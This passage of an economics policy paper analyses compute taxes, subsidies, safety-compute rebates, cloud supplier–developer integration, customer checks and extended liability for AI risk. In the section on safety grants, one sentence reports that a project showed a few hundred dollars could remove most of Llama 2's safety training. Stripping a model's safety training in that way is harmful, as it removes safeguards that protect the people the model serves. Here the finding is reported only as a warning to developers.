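*Inferred effect of integration and of supply at cost on the risk from two developers. The trade-off is steep at θ = 2 and mild at θ = 0.5.*

In the steep case, integration raises the risk slightly, and a rule forcing the supplier to serve the rival at cost raises it more. Without the rule, the high price the rival pays for compute restrains it, much as foreclosure restrained output in the earlier example. A government that opened access would then have a second reason to raise its compute tax. In the mild case, integration and open access both lower the risk, so opening access promotes both competition and safety.

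Integration alone can't produce the near-certain safety in the second claim. However low the internal price, each unit the supplier's developer uses still costs the company 20 to provide, or more if it could have sold the unit to someone else. To leave its rival hopelessly behind, the company would have to charge the rival more or refuse to supply it. It would do so for profit, and nothing would oblige its developer to use the resulting lead to improve safety.

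A tax also changes the ratio between the two developers' compute costs. If the supplier keeps its price at 60, a tax of 20 on all compute raises their costs from 20 and 60 to 40 and 80, so the rival pays twice as much as the integrated developer instead of three times as much. With a subsidy of 10 on all compute, the rival pays five times as much, and with a tax of 20 on rented compute alone, it pays four times as much. The tax authority therefore affects how far ahead the integrated developer gets, even if it only aims to change the total amount of compute.

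Owning shares in a rival weakens the motive to race. If Google and Anthropic were the only two contestants for the same prize, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would reduce its gain from winning by 13.4%, because it would receive that share of the prize even if Anthropic won. The stake does not weaken Anthropic's motive. Google also earns money from the compute Anthropic buys during the race, whoever wins, so it has a reason to want Anthropic to keep racing.

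### One winner and the concentration of power

The argument for favouring one developer is that a secure leader has less reason to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's scores, Gan's comparison of two labs with three, and the second claim in Jensen and colleagues all support this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives evidence of the pressure that a leader would escape, noting that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on whether these work over the long term.

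However, Jensen and colleagues measure success only by the chance of avoiding a disaster, and do not count what a single winner could do with its position. In the steep example, a developer with a 99% discount wins 79% of the time, and one with a 99.9% discount wins 86% of the time. The winner would then be free to charge monopoly prices.

Higher prices may matter less than the influence a company could gain over governments and customers if it alone controlled the most capable AI systems. The government that had subsidized its lead might then find the company hard to regulate. If the company also supplied the compute, rivals could not easily challenge it, because they would need its permission to train a competing model. A decisive lead in AI might also outlast the subsidy that created it, whereas the market power caused by an ordinary subsidy usually fades once the subsidy ends. None of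 these economic models accounts for the harm a lasting lead could do.

Too little competition can also make AI less safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but also that too few firms may enter because they wait to learn from rivals' experiments. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh report critics' concern that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A subsidy that makes one company the winner is especially open to this criticism.

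One way to reduce competitive pressure without making a private company the winner is to have a public developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to the University of Chicago account, it would offer a safer route to AGI and could lead private firms to slow down too. This would still concentrate power, but in a body that voters and courts might control more easily than a company.

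A common limit on the pace of research would keep several developers in the market. In Gan's baseline, applying such a limit to three labs lowers the risk of catastrophe to 6%, compared with 53% when two labs race. If only one of the three slowed to the same pace, the risk would fall only to 57%, because its rivals would still devote 35% of their compute to capability research. A common limit would need enforcement, and it raises competition-law questions because rivals would be coordinating their research. But the government would not have to guess which developer would use a lead responsibly.

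## One tax rate for serving, racing and safety work

A simple compute tax applies the same rate to every chip-hour, whatever the chip is doing. Developers use compute to answer customers, to build stronger models and to make models less dangerous, and a rate that suits one of these uses can be wrong for the others. The right tax per unit of compute for each use is the cost to other people minus the benefit to other people, counting only the costs and benefits that the developer ignores. If the result is negative, the use calls for a subsidy.

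Serving compute probably has a negative gap because of developers' markups, unless the answers do a lot of harm. Safety compute probably has a negative gap too, because much of its benefit goes to the public and to rivals, who can copy a published method for making models more honest. The gap may be small for safety work on everyday errors, where Tsoy's model suggests that competition already makes developers careful. The gap for capability compute could be positive or negative.

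### Why a race can use too much compute

The standard analysis of racing comes from research on patents. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each decide how much to spend on research. More spending raises a firm's chance of success in any year, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm that spends more brings the invention forward, which benefits society, but it also takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, which benefits only the firm. Loury shows that each firm therefore spends more than would be best for all of them together, and that too many firms enter the race. As the number of firms grows, each spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner.

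Suppose an invention is worth 100 when it arrives, the interest rate is 5%, and each unit of research spending adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly rate of success. The best plan is to spend about 19 in total, which produces the invention in 6.7 years on average and leaves a net value of 56. Two firms racing for the prize spend a total of 49, which shortens the average wait to 2.5 years but reduces the net value to 39. A tax of 150% on research spending would bring their total spending back down to about 19.

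This calculation, like Loury's welfare analysis, assumes that the winner's prize equals the invention's full value to society. A new AI model may be worth much more to its users, and to researchers who learn from it, than to its developer. In the example, if the winner receives less than 40% of the social value, the two firms spend too little despite racing. The race alone therefore doesn't show that capability compute has a positive gap. The gap also depends on how much of the benefit developers keep, and on the accidents and misuse that stronger models make possible.

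Other models support the concern about overspending but don't establish how common it is. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) find that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond the best level, whereas competition in the existing product market slows it compared with monopoly. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that firms may overinvest even when inventors can't keep all the benefits. Each firm may do too little research while the industry does too much, because too many firms have entered.

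### Diamond's rule for a single rate

If a government can set only one rate, it has to balance the gaps against each other. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond 1973) solved this problem for users of a congested facility who cause different amounts of harm but all pay the same price. The argument has three steps when applied to compute.

1. With a tax of t, a developer uses compute until the last unit in each use is worth its cost plus t to the developer.
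2. That unit costs society its production cost plus the gap for that use, g. Giving it up therefore benefits society by g - t.
3. A small tax increase leads developers to give up r units in each use, where r differs between uses. The best tax is the one at which the gains and losses, r(g - t), add up to zero.

The solution is an average of the gaps, weighted by how much each use responds to price:

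t* = (r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + r₃g₃) / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

A use of compute has no weight in the average if its users would pay any price, even if it takes up most of the world's compute. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, Struyven's (2012) teaching notes on Diamond's paper, gives the example of a road toll. If the toll mainly keeps clean cars off the road, it achieves less and should be lower.

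Suppose the gap is -30 for serving, +50 for capability and -100 for safety. If serving accounts for 60% of the total response to price, capability for 30% and safety for 10%, the weighted average is -13, so the right policy is a subsidy of 13. If the gaps stay the same but the shares are 40%, 55% and 5%, the average is +10.5, and the right policy is a tax of 10.5. With safety's share fixed at 10%, the right policy changes from a subsidy to a tax once capability's share exceeds about 46%.

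These gaps apply to a developer that gets compute at cost. A supplier's markup acts like an existing tax on all three uses. If an independent developer pays a fixed markup of 20, each gap falls by 20, and the tax of 10.5 in the second case becomes a subsidy of 9.5. If the developer merged with its supplier, the right rate would again be a tax of 10.5. A government that had to set the same rate for integrated and independent developers would need to average the two rates, weighted by how much each group responds. If each group accounted for half of the response, the right rate would be a tax of 0.5.

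Even the best single rate achieves little when the gaps differ this much. The table compares it with policies that each target only one use, assuming that demand for compute is linear in price.

| Policy | Responses of 60%, 30% and 10% | Responses of 40%, 55% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best single rate on all compute | 7% | 5% |
| Subsidy of 30 on serving only | 24% | 16% |
| Tax of 50 on capability only | 33% | 62% |
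| Subsidy of 100 on safety only | 44% | 22% |

*Share of the gain from three separate, correct rates that each policy would achieve. Responses are for serving, capability and safety, in that order.*

The rule can also fail when one person's use of compute affects another's. In an example in Struyven's notes, two people harm each other, but the best surcharge is zero because a higher price makes one use less, the other then uses more, and the two changes in harm cancel exactly. Diamond finds that the price should be lower when the most harmful users are insensitive to price but sensitive to congestion. A chip shortage could produce this pattern. If a tax leads a business with thin margins to leave the queue for chips, a developer in a race may take its place. The tax then moves compute from serving to racing without reducing the total.

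### Taxing an input or a product instead of the harm

A compute tax falls on an input rather than directly on the harm it is meant to reduce. Plott (1966), in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, considers a factory whose smoke damages a nearby business. Economists since Pigou had usually proposed taxing the factory's product. Plott argues that this is right only under restrictive conditions, and that the tax should fall on the smoke or, under certain conditions, on the input that creates it.

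For AI, a tax on the product would be a tax on sales of AI services. It would give a developer no reason to make its models safer, and it could backfire, since a developer that sells fewer answers may use the spare machines to train a stronger model. A compute tax avoids this, because a chip costs the same to use for either purpose. But it also falls on safety work, like a coal tax on a factory that burns some of its coal to run the filters on its chimney. In the example with a tax of 10.5, the developer pays the tax even on safety work that should get a subsidy of 100 per unit.

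### Safety work as a clean-up service

Developers may also do too little safety work because they buy some of what they need for it from sellers with market power. *Environmental Regulation and the Eco-industry* (David and Sinclair-Desgagné, 2004) models this problem for pollution. A polluter with no market power buys clean-up services from a few specialised firms, which charge more than their costs. A pollution tax equal to the harm would then lead the polluter to buy too little clean-up, so the best tax is higher than the harm.

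Under the formulas in the paper's appendix, a tax equal to the harm leads the polluter to buy only a quarter of the right amount of clean-up if there is one seller, and about three quarters if four sellers compete. With one seller, doubling the tax would bring clean-up to the right level but cut the polluter's output too far, so the best tax is between the two. A follow-up, *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry* (Nimubona and Sinclair-Desgagné, 2005), also models polluters with market power. Their market power lowers the best tax and can cancel the effect of the sellers' market power, leaving Pigou's original rate.

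For an AI developer, the equivalents of clean-up services are outside testing, security reviews and compute for safety research. The argument for a higher tax also applies to a charge on harm itself, such as legal liability for accidents, because the charge would make a developer want more safety work. A compute tax makes safety work more expensive, so the argument doesn't apply to it. If a cloud company marks up the compute a developer uses for safety, that is a reason to tax that compute at a lower rate.

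Rules that fix the amount of clean-up can increase the sellers' market power. David and Sinclair-Desgagné point out that a polluter that must buy a set amount will pay almost any price for it, unless the government caps the price, the polluter can shut down or new sellers can enter. Similarly, a rule that every developer must devote a fifth of its compute to safety could help an integrated supplier, because rival developers would have to buy safety compute at the supplier's price while its own developer got it at cost.

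David and Sinclair-Desgagné (2010) compare ways of combining a pollution tax with a subsidy when only some polluters buy clean-up from outside firms. They find that the combination can produce the ideal outcome if it subsidises the clean-up firms' output, but not if it subsidises the polluters' clean-up efforts. This is probably because polluters that do their own clean-up pay no markup, so they don't need a subsidy to offset one. In AI, an integrated developer's safety work needs a subsidy only for its benefit to others, while an independent developer's safety work also needs one to offset the supplier's markup. When public money is costly, they find that a pollution tax alone can be better, although the subsidy remains worthwhile if there are few clean-up firms.

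### A rebate for safety compute

One way to set separate rates is to tax all compute and pay rebates to developers that prove they used it for serving or safety. With the gaps from the example, the government would charge 50 on every unit, then pay back 80 for serving and 150 for safety. Developers would pay a net 50 per unit for capability work, and receive a net 30 for serving and 100 for safety. They would have to show that they qualified for a rebate, so the government would not have to search for capability work.

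The obvious weakness is that developers can relabel capability compute as safety compute, gaining 150 per unit. If auditors catch one such unit in ten, the penalty must exceed 1,500 per unit caught to make relabelling unprofitable.

A rebate of 100 on safety compute with no other tax is simpler, but it can do damage if capability work is relabelled as safety work to claim it. With responses of 60% for serving, 30% for capability work and 10% for safety work, the rebate does more harm than good once more than a sixth of capability compute receives it. With responses of 40%, 55% and 5%, that threshold falls to less than a twentieth. A government that expects some relabelling should therefore offer a smaller rebate. If a tenth of capability compute receives it, Diamond's rule applied to all recipients gives a rebate of 65 in the first case and 21 in the second.

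Some work belongs in both categories. Training a model to follow instructions can make it refuse dangerous requests and also makes it easier to sell. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example from computer security, where the skills that let a model find and fix weaknesses also help attackers exploit them. The company suggests that some skills, such as detecting attacks, may favour defenders, and it invites researchers to test whether training can improve these without improving the others much.

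In principle, the rebate for safety work that also adds capability should equal its safety benefit minus the harm from the added capability. A project with a benefit of 100 per unit and a harm of 60 would get a rebate of 40. If the harm were 120, it would pay a tax of 20. *About polluting eco-industries* studies clean-up firms that themselves pollute, and finds that when the damage they cause is high, the best amount of clean-up and the number of active firms both fall as the damage increases. An official would find it very difficult to estimate the safety benefit and the harm of each AI project. A few broad categories with modest rebates would be easier to run, though they would leave out some useful work.

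Self-supplied compute makes these checks harder. When a developer rents from an independent cloud company, auditors can use that company's bills as an outside record of total use, even if the bills don't show what the compute was for. A developer that runs its own data centre keeps all the records itself. It can also move a job between projects or owners within the company without a sale. Auditors could install meters and inspect a sample of jobs, but they would need access to the developer's systems and enough expertise to recognise what a training run is for.

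Ownership also makes it easier to profit from running pointless jobs for the rebate. A renter loses money on such a job unless the rebate exceeds the rental price. A developer with idle chips pays for little more than electricity, so a much smaller rebate could make the job worthwhile. The same is true of a renter with unused hours under a purchase commitment, because the renter owes the money for those hours either way.

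### Grants for safety research

Most existing support for safety compute is grants to outside researchers. The largest pool in the table below is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute. When it launched in July 2025, it offered up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports first-round awards of more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. According to the same source, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

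| Programme | Support |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million per project, with cloud and model credits available |
| Thinking Machines Lab grants | Up to $50,000 of credits per project |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, compute support and model credits, amounts not stated |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Free use of 80 Nvidia A100 chips |

*Grants and free compute for outside safety researchers.*

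OpenAI's fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), fellows must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or dataset, and don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems. The cluster run by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has shrunk (*Compute Cluster*). In September 2025 the center listed 256 chips and accepted new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

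These programmes are tiny compared with developers' own spending. Anthropic spent the equivalent of the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $34 million) on compute and infrastructure roughly every 17 hours in the first half of 2026. Credits also cost the donor less than their face value if the cloud company's price includes a markup or the chips would otherwise have sat idle.

Small grants are easier to police. The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* describes a review of each proposal and the team's past research, a 48-hour limit on ordinary jobs and a lower priority for jobs that need many chips. Even a job that used all 80 chips for 48 hours would get only 3,840 chip-hours, which leaves little room to hide a large training run. But a small project can still serve both safety research and misuse. One project on the cluster showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to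 remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model. The result warned developers about the weakness, but it also showed others that they could exploit it cheaply.

Grants also suit outside researchers better than large developers. Like the fixed-sum vouchers discussed earlier, a grant gives a developer that already spends billions on compute little reason to do more safety work, whereas a rebate on each extra unit of safety compute gives it one. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, it argued that leading developers are uniquely placed to do safety research that needs large amounts of compute, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI has an interest in that view, but if it is right, grants to outsiders can't replace a rebate for developers, even though developers' claims are much harder to check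 than outsiders'.

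## Whether suppliers have reason to check their customers

A cloud company knows who pays for its machines, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Several proposals would therefore have cloud companies check their customers on the government's behalf and refuse the dangerous ones. A check can distinguish a harmful project from a harmless one that uses the same number of chips, which a uniform compute tax can't do. But the cloud company earns money from every customer it accepts, and it may own part of the customer or compete with it.

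### What a supplier could check

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute suppliers protect AI models from theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify customers' identities and activities, and enforce rules by limiting or cutting off access. Banks already do similar work when they identify customers and help stop money laundering.

Heim and colleagues think that suppliers could do much of this with data they already collect for billing. A supplier can estimate the total computation a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations. Patterns of chip use and network traffic can probably also show whether a large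 job is training a model or serving customers, but they don't show what the model is learning. To confirm which data or safety tests a developer used, the supplier would have to see the developer's code and data, or use hardware that lets the developer prove one fact without revealing the rest. In 2024 nobody had fully tested such hardware for this purpose.

Later proposals are more specific about what suppliers should do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have suppliers report each customer's total to the US export-control agency twice a year, after comparing it with the hours they billed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require suppliers to deny large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks on a customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose,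 but warns that a customer refused by one supplier can split its work among others or move it abroad. To detect this, Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers share information and monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much.

Privacy is a common objection to checking customers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's view that identity checks by cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme covers only the few companies that use enough compute to build the most advanced models, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. This reply is stronger for training models than for serving them to users. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training usually involves a few identifiable customers with long jobs, while a model in use receives huge numbers of small requests, many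 of them generated by software. Monitoring those requests would also reveal what individual people ask.

### The supplier's choice

Suppose a contract would earn a cloud supplier $40 million after costs, and the customer's work carries expected public harm of $100 million. The supplier bears some share of that harm through fines or lawsuits. If the price is fixed, the supplier is better off refusing the customer only if its share exceeds 40%.

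Now suppose the supplier also owns 27% of the customer, as Microsoft did of OpenAI in late 2025, and the customer would earn $60 million from the work after paying for compute. The supplier's gain rises by $16.2 million, so it refuses only if it bears more than about 56% of the harm. The $60 million is net of what the customer itself expects to lose in an accident, so the stake exposes the supplier to part of that loss but not to most of the harm to the public. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that an ordinary investor would press a developer to use less compute, but one that sells the compute gains when the developer uses more.

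A supplier with a competing developer has the opposite bias. If the customer would take $30 million of profit from the supplier's own developer, the contract is worth only $10 million to the supplier, and the threshold falls to 10%. Such a supplier is quicker to refuse a dangerous customer, but it may refuse safe ones too. If the customer would take more than $40 million, the supplier gains by refusing even when there is no risk. This is ordinary foreclosure, which the supplier could use a safety check to justify.

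These thresholds assume that the supplier must decide without learning more about the applicant. Suppose instead that the $100 million is an average across applicants: one in ten would cause expected harm of $1 billion, the others would cause none, and a $2 million check can tell which is which. A supplier that checks and refuses the harmful applicants gives up a tenth of its expected gain and pays for the check, but avoids its share of the harm.

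| Supplier's tie to the customer | Gain from the contract | Share of harm that makes it refuse without checking | Share of harm that makes it check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | 40% | 6% |
| Owns 27% | $56.2 million | 56% | 7.6% |
| Own developer would lose $30 million | $10 million | 10% | 3% |
| Owns 27%, and own developer would lose $30 million | $26.2 million | 26% | 4.6% |
| Owns 100% | $100 million | 100% | 12% |

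*Minimum share of the expected harm that the supplier must bear. The last two columns assume expected harm of $100 million per applicant.*

Even modest liability can therefore make a supplier check its customers, if the check is cheap and accurate. But real checks leave doubt, and the supplier's interests then affect how it acts on the evidence. Suppose the supplier bears 30% of any harm and estimates after a check that the applicant has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The expected harm is $50 million, of which the supplier bears $15 million. An unconnected supplier and a part-owner both accept the customer. A supplier whose own developer would lose $30 million refuses, even though the companies together would gain $70 million from the contract. If the chance of danger is 15%, the supplier's share of the expected harm is $45 million. An unconnected supplier now refuses, but the part-owner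 still accepts, although the expected harm of $150 million exceeds the $100 million that supplier and customer would earn.

One remedy is for the supplier to keep the records and control access while a regulator or independent reviewer decides doubtful cases and hears appeals. Outside review also matters for rules on fair treatment. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* proposes both customer checks and a duty on cloud companies to be neutral between customers. That duty would need an exception for dangerous customers, and a supplier that applied the exception alone could use it against rivals.

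### When the supplier owns the developer

A company that owns its developer outright counts the developer's whole $60 million as its own, so it drops the project only if it bears the full harm. When it bears the full harm, its decision is right for society, leaving aside any benefit to the developer's users, because the project must earn enough to cover all the damage. An unconnected supplier with full liability would refuse any customer whose expected harm exceeded $40 million, unless the customer agreed to pay more.

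The owner can also inspect the developer's code and change its plans, which an outside supplier usually can't do. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, suggests that integrated companies may be better placed to meet strict security standards, but that regulators may find it harder to enforce reporting rules on them because less information is public. As with rebates for safety compute, regulators also have no outside company's records to check. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, so that it can't avoid them by calling the use internal.

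Heim and colleagues also warn that suppliers and developers with close ties have unusually strong incentives to "collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. The closer the tie, the larger the fine needed to prevent this. Suppose an honest report would end the project in the example, and inspectors discover one false report in four. To make lying unprofitable on average, the fine must exceed $160 million for an unconnected supplier, about $225 million for one with a 27% stake, and $400 million for an owner. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny of linked companies, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for suppliers.

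### Making suppliers pay for accidents

Suppliers would bear part of the harm if courts held them liable for accidents their customers cause. Economists call this extended liability. The usual argument for it is that the company that caused the accident may be too poor to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to be careful. The best-studied example is the 1980 American law on polluted land, under which courts have made some banks pay to clean up their borrowers' sites.

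Making the supplier more liable can make the developer less careful. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed this for a bank and a borrower, and the argument also applies to a compute supplier and a developer.

1. A developer would earn $100 million before paying for compute, but an accident would wipe it out. The chance of an accident is 10%, or 5% if the developer spends $4 million on precautions.
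2. Supplying the compute costs $10 million, and competition keeps the supplier's expected profit at zero. If the supplier has no liability, it charges about $10.5 million, payable only if no accident happens. Precautions then protect enough profit to be worth their cost, so the developer takes them.
3. Now the supplier must pay $300 million after an accident. Even if it expected precautions, it would have to charge about $26 million. The developer would have less profit to protect, and precautions would no longer pay.
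4. The supplier foresees this and charges about $44 million. The developer takes no precautions, and the chance of an accident doubles to 10%.

In this example, liability of up to $180 million would help compensate victims without reducing care. Pitchford likewise finds that partial liability for the lender is the most efficient rule. Requiring owners to put a minimum amount of their own money into the firm works equally well, because it gives them more to lose.

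The result changes if the supplier can see whether the developer takes precautions. It would then charge a careful developer $26 million and a careless one $44 million, and the developer would choose to be careful. So customer checks affect whether liability works at all. Boyer and Laffont (1997) reach a similar conclusion about banks in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*. If a bank knows everything about the borrower's activities, making the bank fully liable leads to the right decisions. If it can't observe the borrower's care, full liability stops too many projects, and borrowers still take too little care too often. Partial liability may do better, but in some cases the liability needed to ensure care is so high that the bank won't lend.

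Whether it helps to make a firm's business partner liable for accidents also depends on who has the bargaining power. Hiriart and Martimort (2005), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, study a government that rewards a firm for avoiding accidents but can't observe its care. The firm has no money to pay fines, so the government can only motivate it with rewards that exceed the cost of its care. A powerful business partner wants that extra money, so it writes a contract that weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. Making the partner pay for accidents corrects this. Partner liability adds nothing if the government can regulate the contract between them, or if the firm has most of the bargaining power.

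The partner must also have enough money. Suppose an accident would cost 90, and avoiding it with probability *e* costs the firm 50*e*². Suppose also that the partner has all the bargaining power and each dollar of public money costs society $1.30. The ideal probability of avoiding the accident is 90%. Hiriart and Martimort's formulas give 73% if courts can seize at least about 53 of the partner's own wealth, and 53% if they can seize less than about 28. In this example, the partner doesn't need enough wealth to pay for the whole accident. The largest cloud companies could easily pay for ordinary accidents, though no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

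In a 2001 reply to comments on the paper, Pitchford also accepts that a lender's wealth and bargaining power reduce the perverse effect. Liability should therefore work better for a cloud company that supplies a small, dependent developer than for one that competes to serve OpenAI or Anthropic.

Evidence from banks is more favourable to extended liability than Pitchford's model. In 1990, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama ruled that a bank could be liable for a polluted site merely because it could influence how the borrower handled waste. In 1996, Congress limited liability to banks that were involved in the borrower's daily operations. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, compares factories in those three states with factories elsewhere before and after 1996. After the change, on-site pollution rose by 13.7% and firms became 17.5% more likely to break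 an environmental rule at least once. Production did not measurably change. The effect was stronger for firms with a lot of debt, which suggests that banks had used their influence to make borrowers more careful.

A cloud company may have even more influence over its customers than a bank does, since it can switch off the machines. But the danger of a training run is harder to judge than that of leaking chemical drums, which a bank's inspector can see. The 1996 law also points to a risk in designing such rules. If cloud companies were liable only for customers whose work they followed closely, they would have a reason to avoid checking on their customers.

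Liability can also make a supplier less willing to cut off a customer after an accident. *Environmental Risks: Should Banks Be Liable?* finds that liable banks are more willing to refinance a borrower that has caused an accident. This is probably because a borrower that stays in business can help pay for the damage. Similarly, a liable cloud company might keep supplying a developer it would otherwise have dropped.

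### How a subsidy raises the cost of refusal

A compute subsidy makes each customer more valuable to the supplier. If the supplier captured half of the subsidy, as in the running example, a $20 million subsidy on the $40 million contract would raise the supplier's gain to $50 million, and it would refuse the customer only if it bore more than 50% of the harm. The customer would probably buy more compute, but the supplier's profit and the harm would then grow in proportion, so the threshold would stay at 50%. A tax of the same size would lower the threshold to 30%.

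A government that subsidises compute may therefore also need to raise suppliers' liability. It could also pay the subsidy only on sales to customers that have passed a check. In the example, the supplier would then spend $2 million on a check to gain $10 million from the subsidy, even if it bore none of the harm. An independent reviewer would have to decide who passed, because the subsidy gives the supplier another reason to approve everyone.

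Competition between suppliers lowers the margin on each contract, so a supplier loses less profit by refusing a customer. But the customer can then buy from a competitor, and one supplier's refusal prevents little harm unless the others apply the same standard.

### What the law requires

Cloud companies already have some duties to monitor their customers. Heim and colleagues mention laws that require cloud companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material, and others that may require them to restrict terrorist content. American plans for AI customers went further. Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*), directed suppliers to report foreign customers that trained very large models.

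The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a rule requiring suppliers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Suppliers would also have had to report foreign training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. The government could have banned or restricted particular foreign customers, or customers in whole countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2025, a database of AI laws still listed the rule as proposed. The identity checks rest on an earlier order, from January 2021, so the end of Executive Order 14110 did not by itself remove their legal basis.

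The draft rule would not have covered American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would have left out the partnerships where suppliers' conflicts of interest are greatest. Heim and colleagues add that the rule gave the government no explicit power to make a supplier stop a foreign customer's training run on the grounds that someone might misuse the model later.

Suppliers can already refuse customers without a new law. Heim and colleagues describe closing accounts as a widely used tool, and suppliers can write safety conditions into their terms of service. Closing a small account costs a cloud company very little, but closing a large one could cost it far more. Anthropic's minimum purchases from Google alone, for example, average about $17 billion a year.

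## How large the markups, demand responses and harms are

The formulas depend on the markup, the demand response and the size of the harm. Company accounts give rough estimates of markups, and a few recent studies estimate how AI use responds to price. Estimates of harm are much less certain because they rest on forecasts of accidents that have not happened.

### Markups in the accounts

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, up from 73.4% a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2025). At that margin, a chip that costs Nvidia $25 to produce would sell for about $100.

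The markup in the formulas is price minus the cost of making one more unit, which gross margin can overstate or understate. Accountants average production costs over all units and include items, such as write-downs of old stock, that don't rise with each sale. Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and memory chips account for most of the latest increase. Once Nvidia is committed to paying for memory, using it in one more product adds little cost unless Nvidia could resell it. But if Nvidia has to outbid other buyers for extra memory, the next unit costs more to make than the average one. Part of what Nvidia pays its suppliers is their own markup, which is not a cost to society.

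The need to pay for research explains little of Nvidia's high gross margin. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia spent about 10% of its revenue on research, sales and administration, which left an operating margin of 63%.

Amazon (2026) reports that its cloud business had sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion in the quarter to September 30, a margin of 39%. This covers ordinary storage and business computing as well as AI. The margin is calculated after subtracting depreciation, the yearly cost of wear on data centres, which doesn't rise when a customer uses an idle chip for another hour. The markup over the cost of that hour is therefore higher than 39%. But the margin still includes the return that investors require on the money they have put into data centres, so the lasting profit is lower.

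Anthropic's margin has changed faster than either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion. That left 85% of revenue, up from 12% a year earlier. Subtracting marketing and cloud marketplace fees as well lowers the 85% to 66%. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported a gross margin of minus 94% for 2024 and a company forecast of 77% by 2028.

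Outside estimates have been far from the company's figures. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. This is close to the 45% of revenue left after subtracting all of the company's compute costs in the first half, including training, so the gap may be mostly due to different definitions of gross margin. Anthropic runs all its work on shared machines and doesn't disclose how it divides them between training and serving.

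A shortage also raises the true cost of serving a customer. In the third quarter, Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term deals that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If one more answer needs compute that costs twice the average, the margin on that answer is 71% instead of 85%.

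A developer's costs also include its supplier's markup. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025. Some of that money was Microsoft's profit, so OpenAI's margin understates the total markup its customers pay.

Developers now appear to earn most of the markup between the cloud and the customer. Anthropic's customers paid almost $7 for each dollar of compute used to serve them. If its cloud providers earned Amazon's 39% margin, removing their markup would save Anthropic about 6% of revenue. In the running example, by contrast, the supplier's markup was 40 and the developer's was 20. A merger might therefore lower prices by less than the example suggests, although this depends on how much of the saving the developer passes on.

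### How AI use responds to price

The best available estimates come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software companies access to hundreds of models. Customers pay per token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Several companies often host the same open model, one that anyone can download and run, at different prices. The study compares these prices with the number of tokens each host sells per day, using 32,539 observations.

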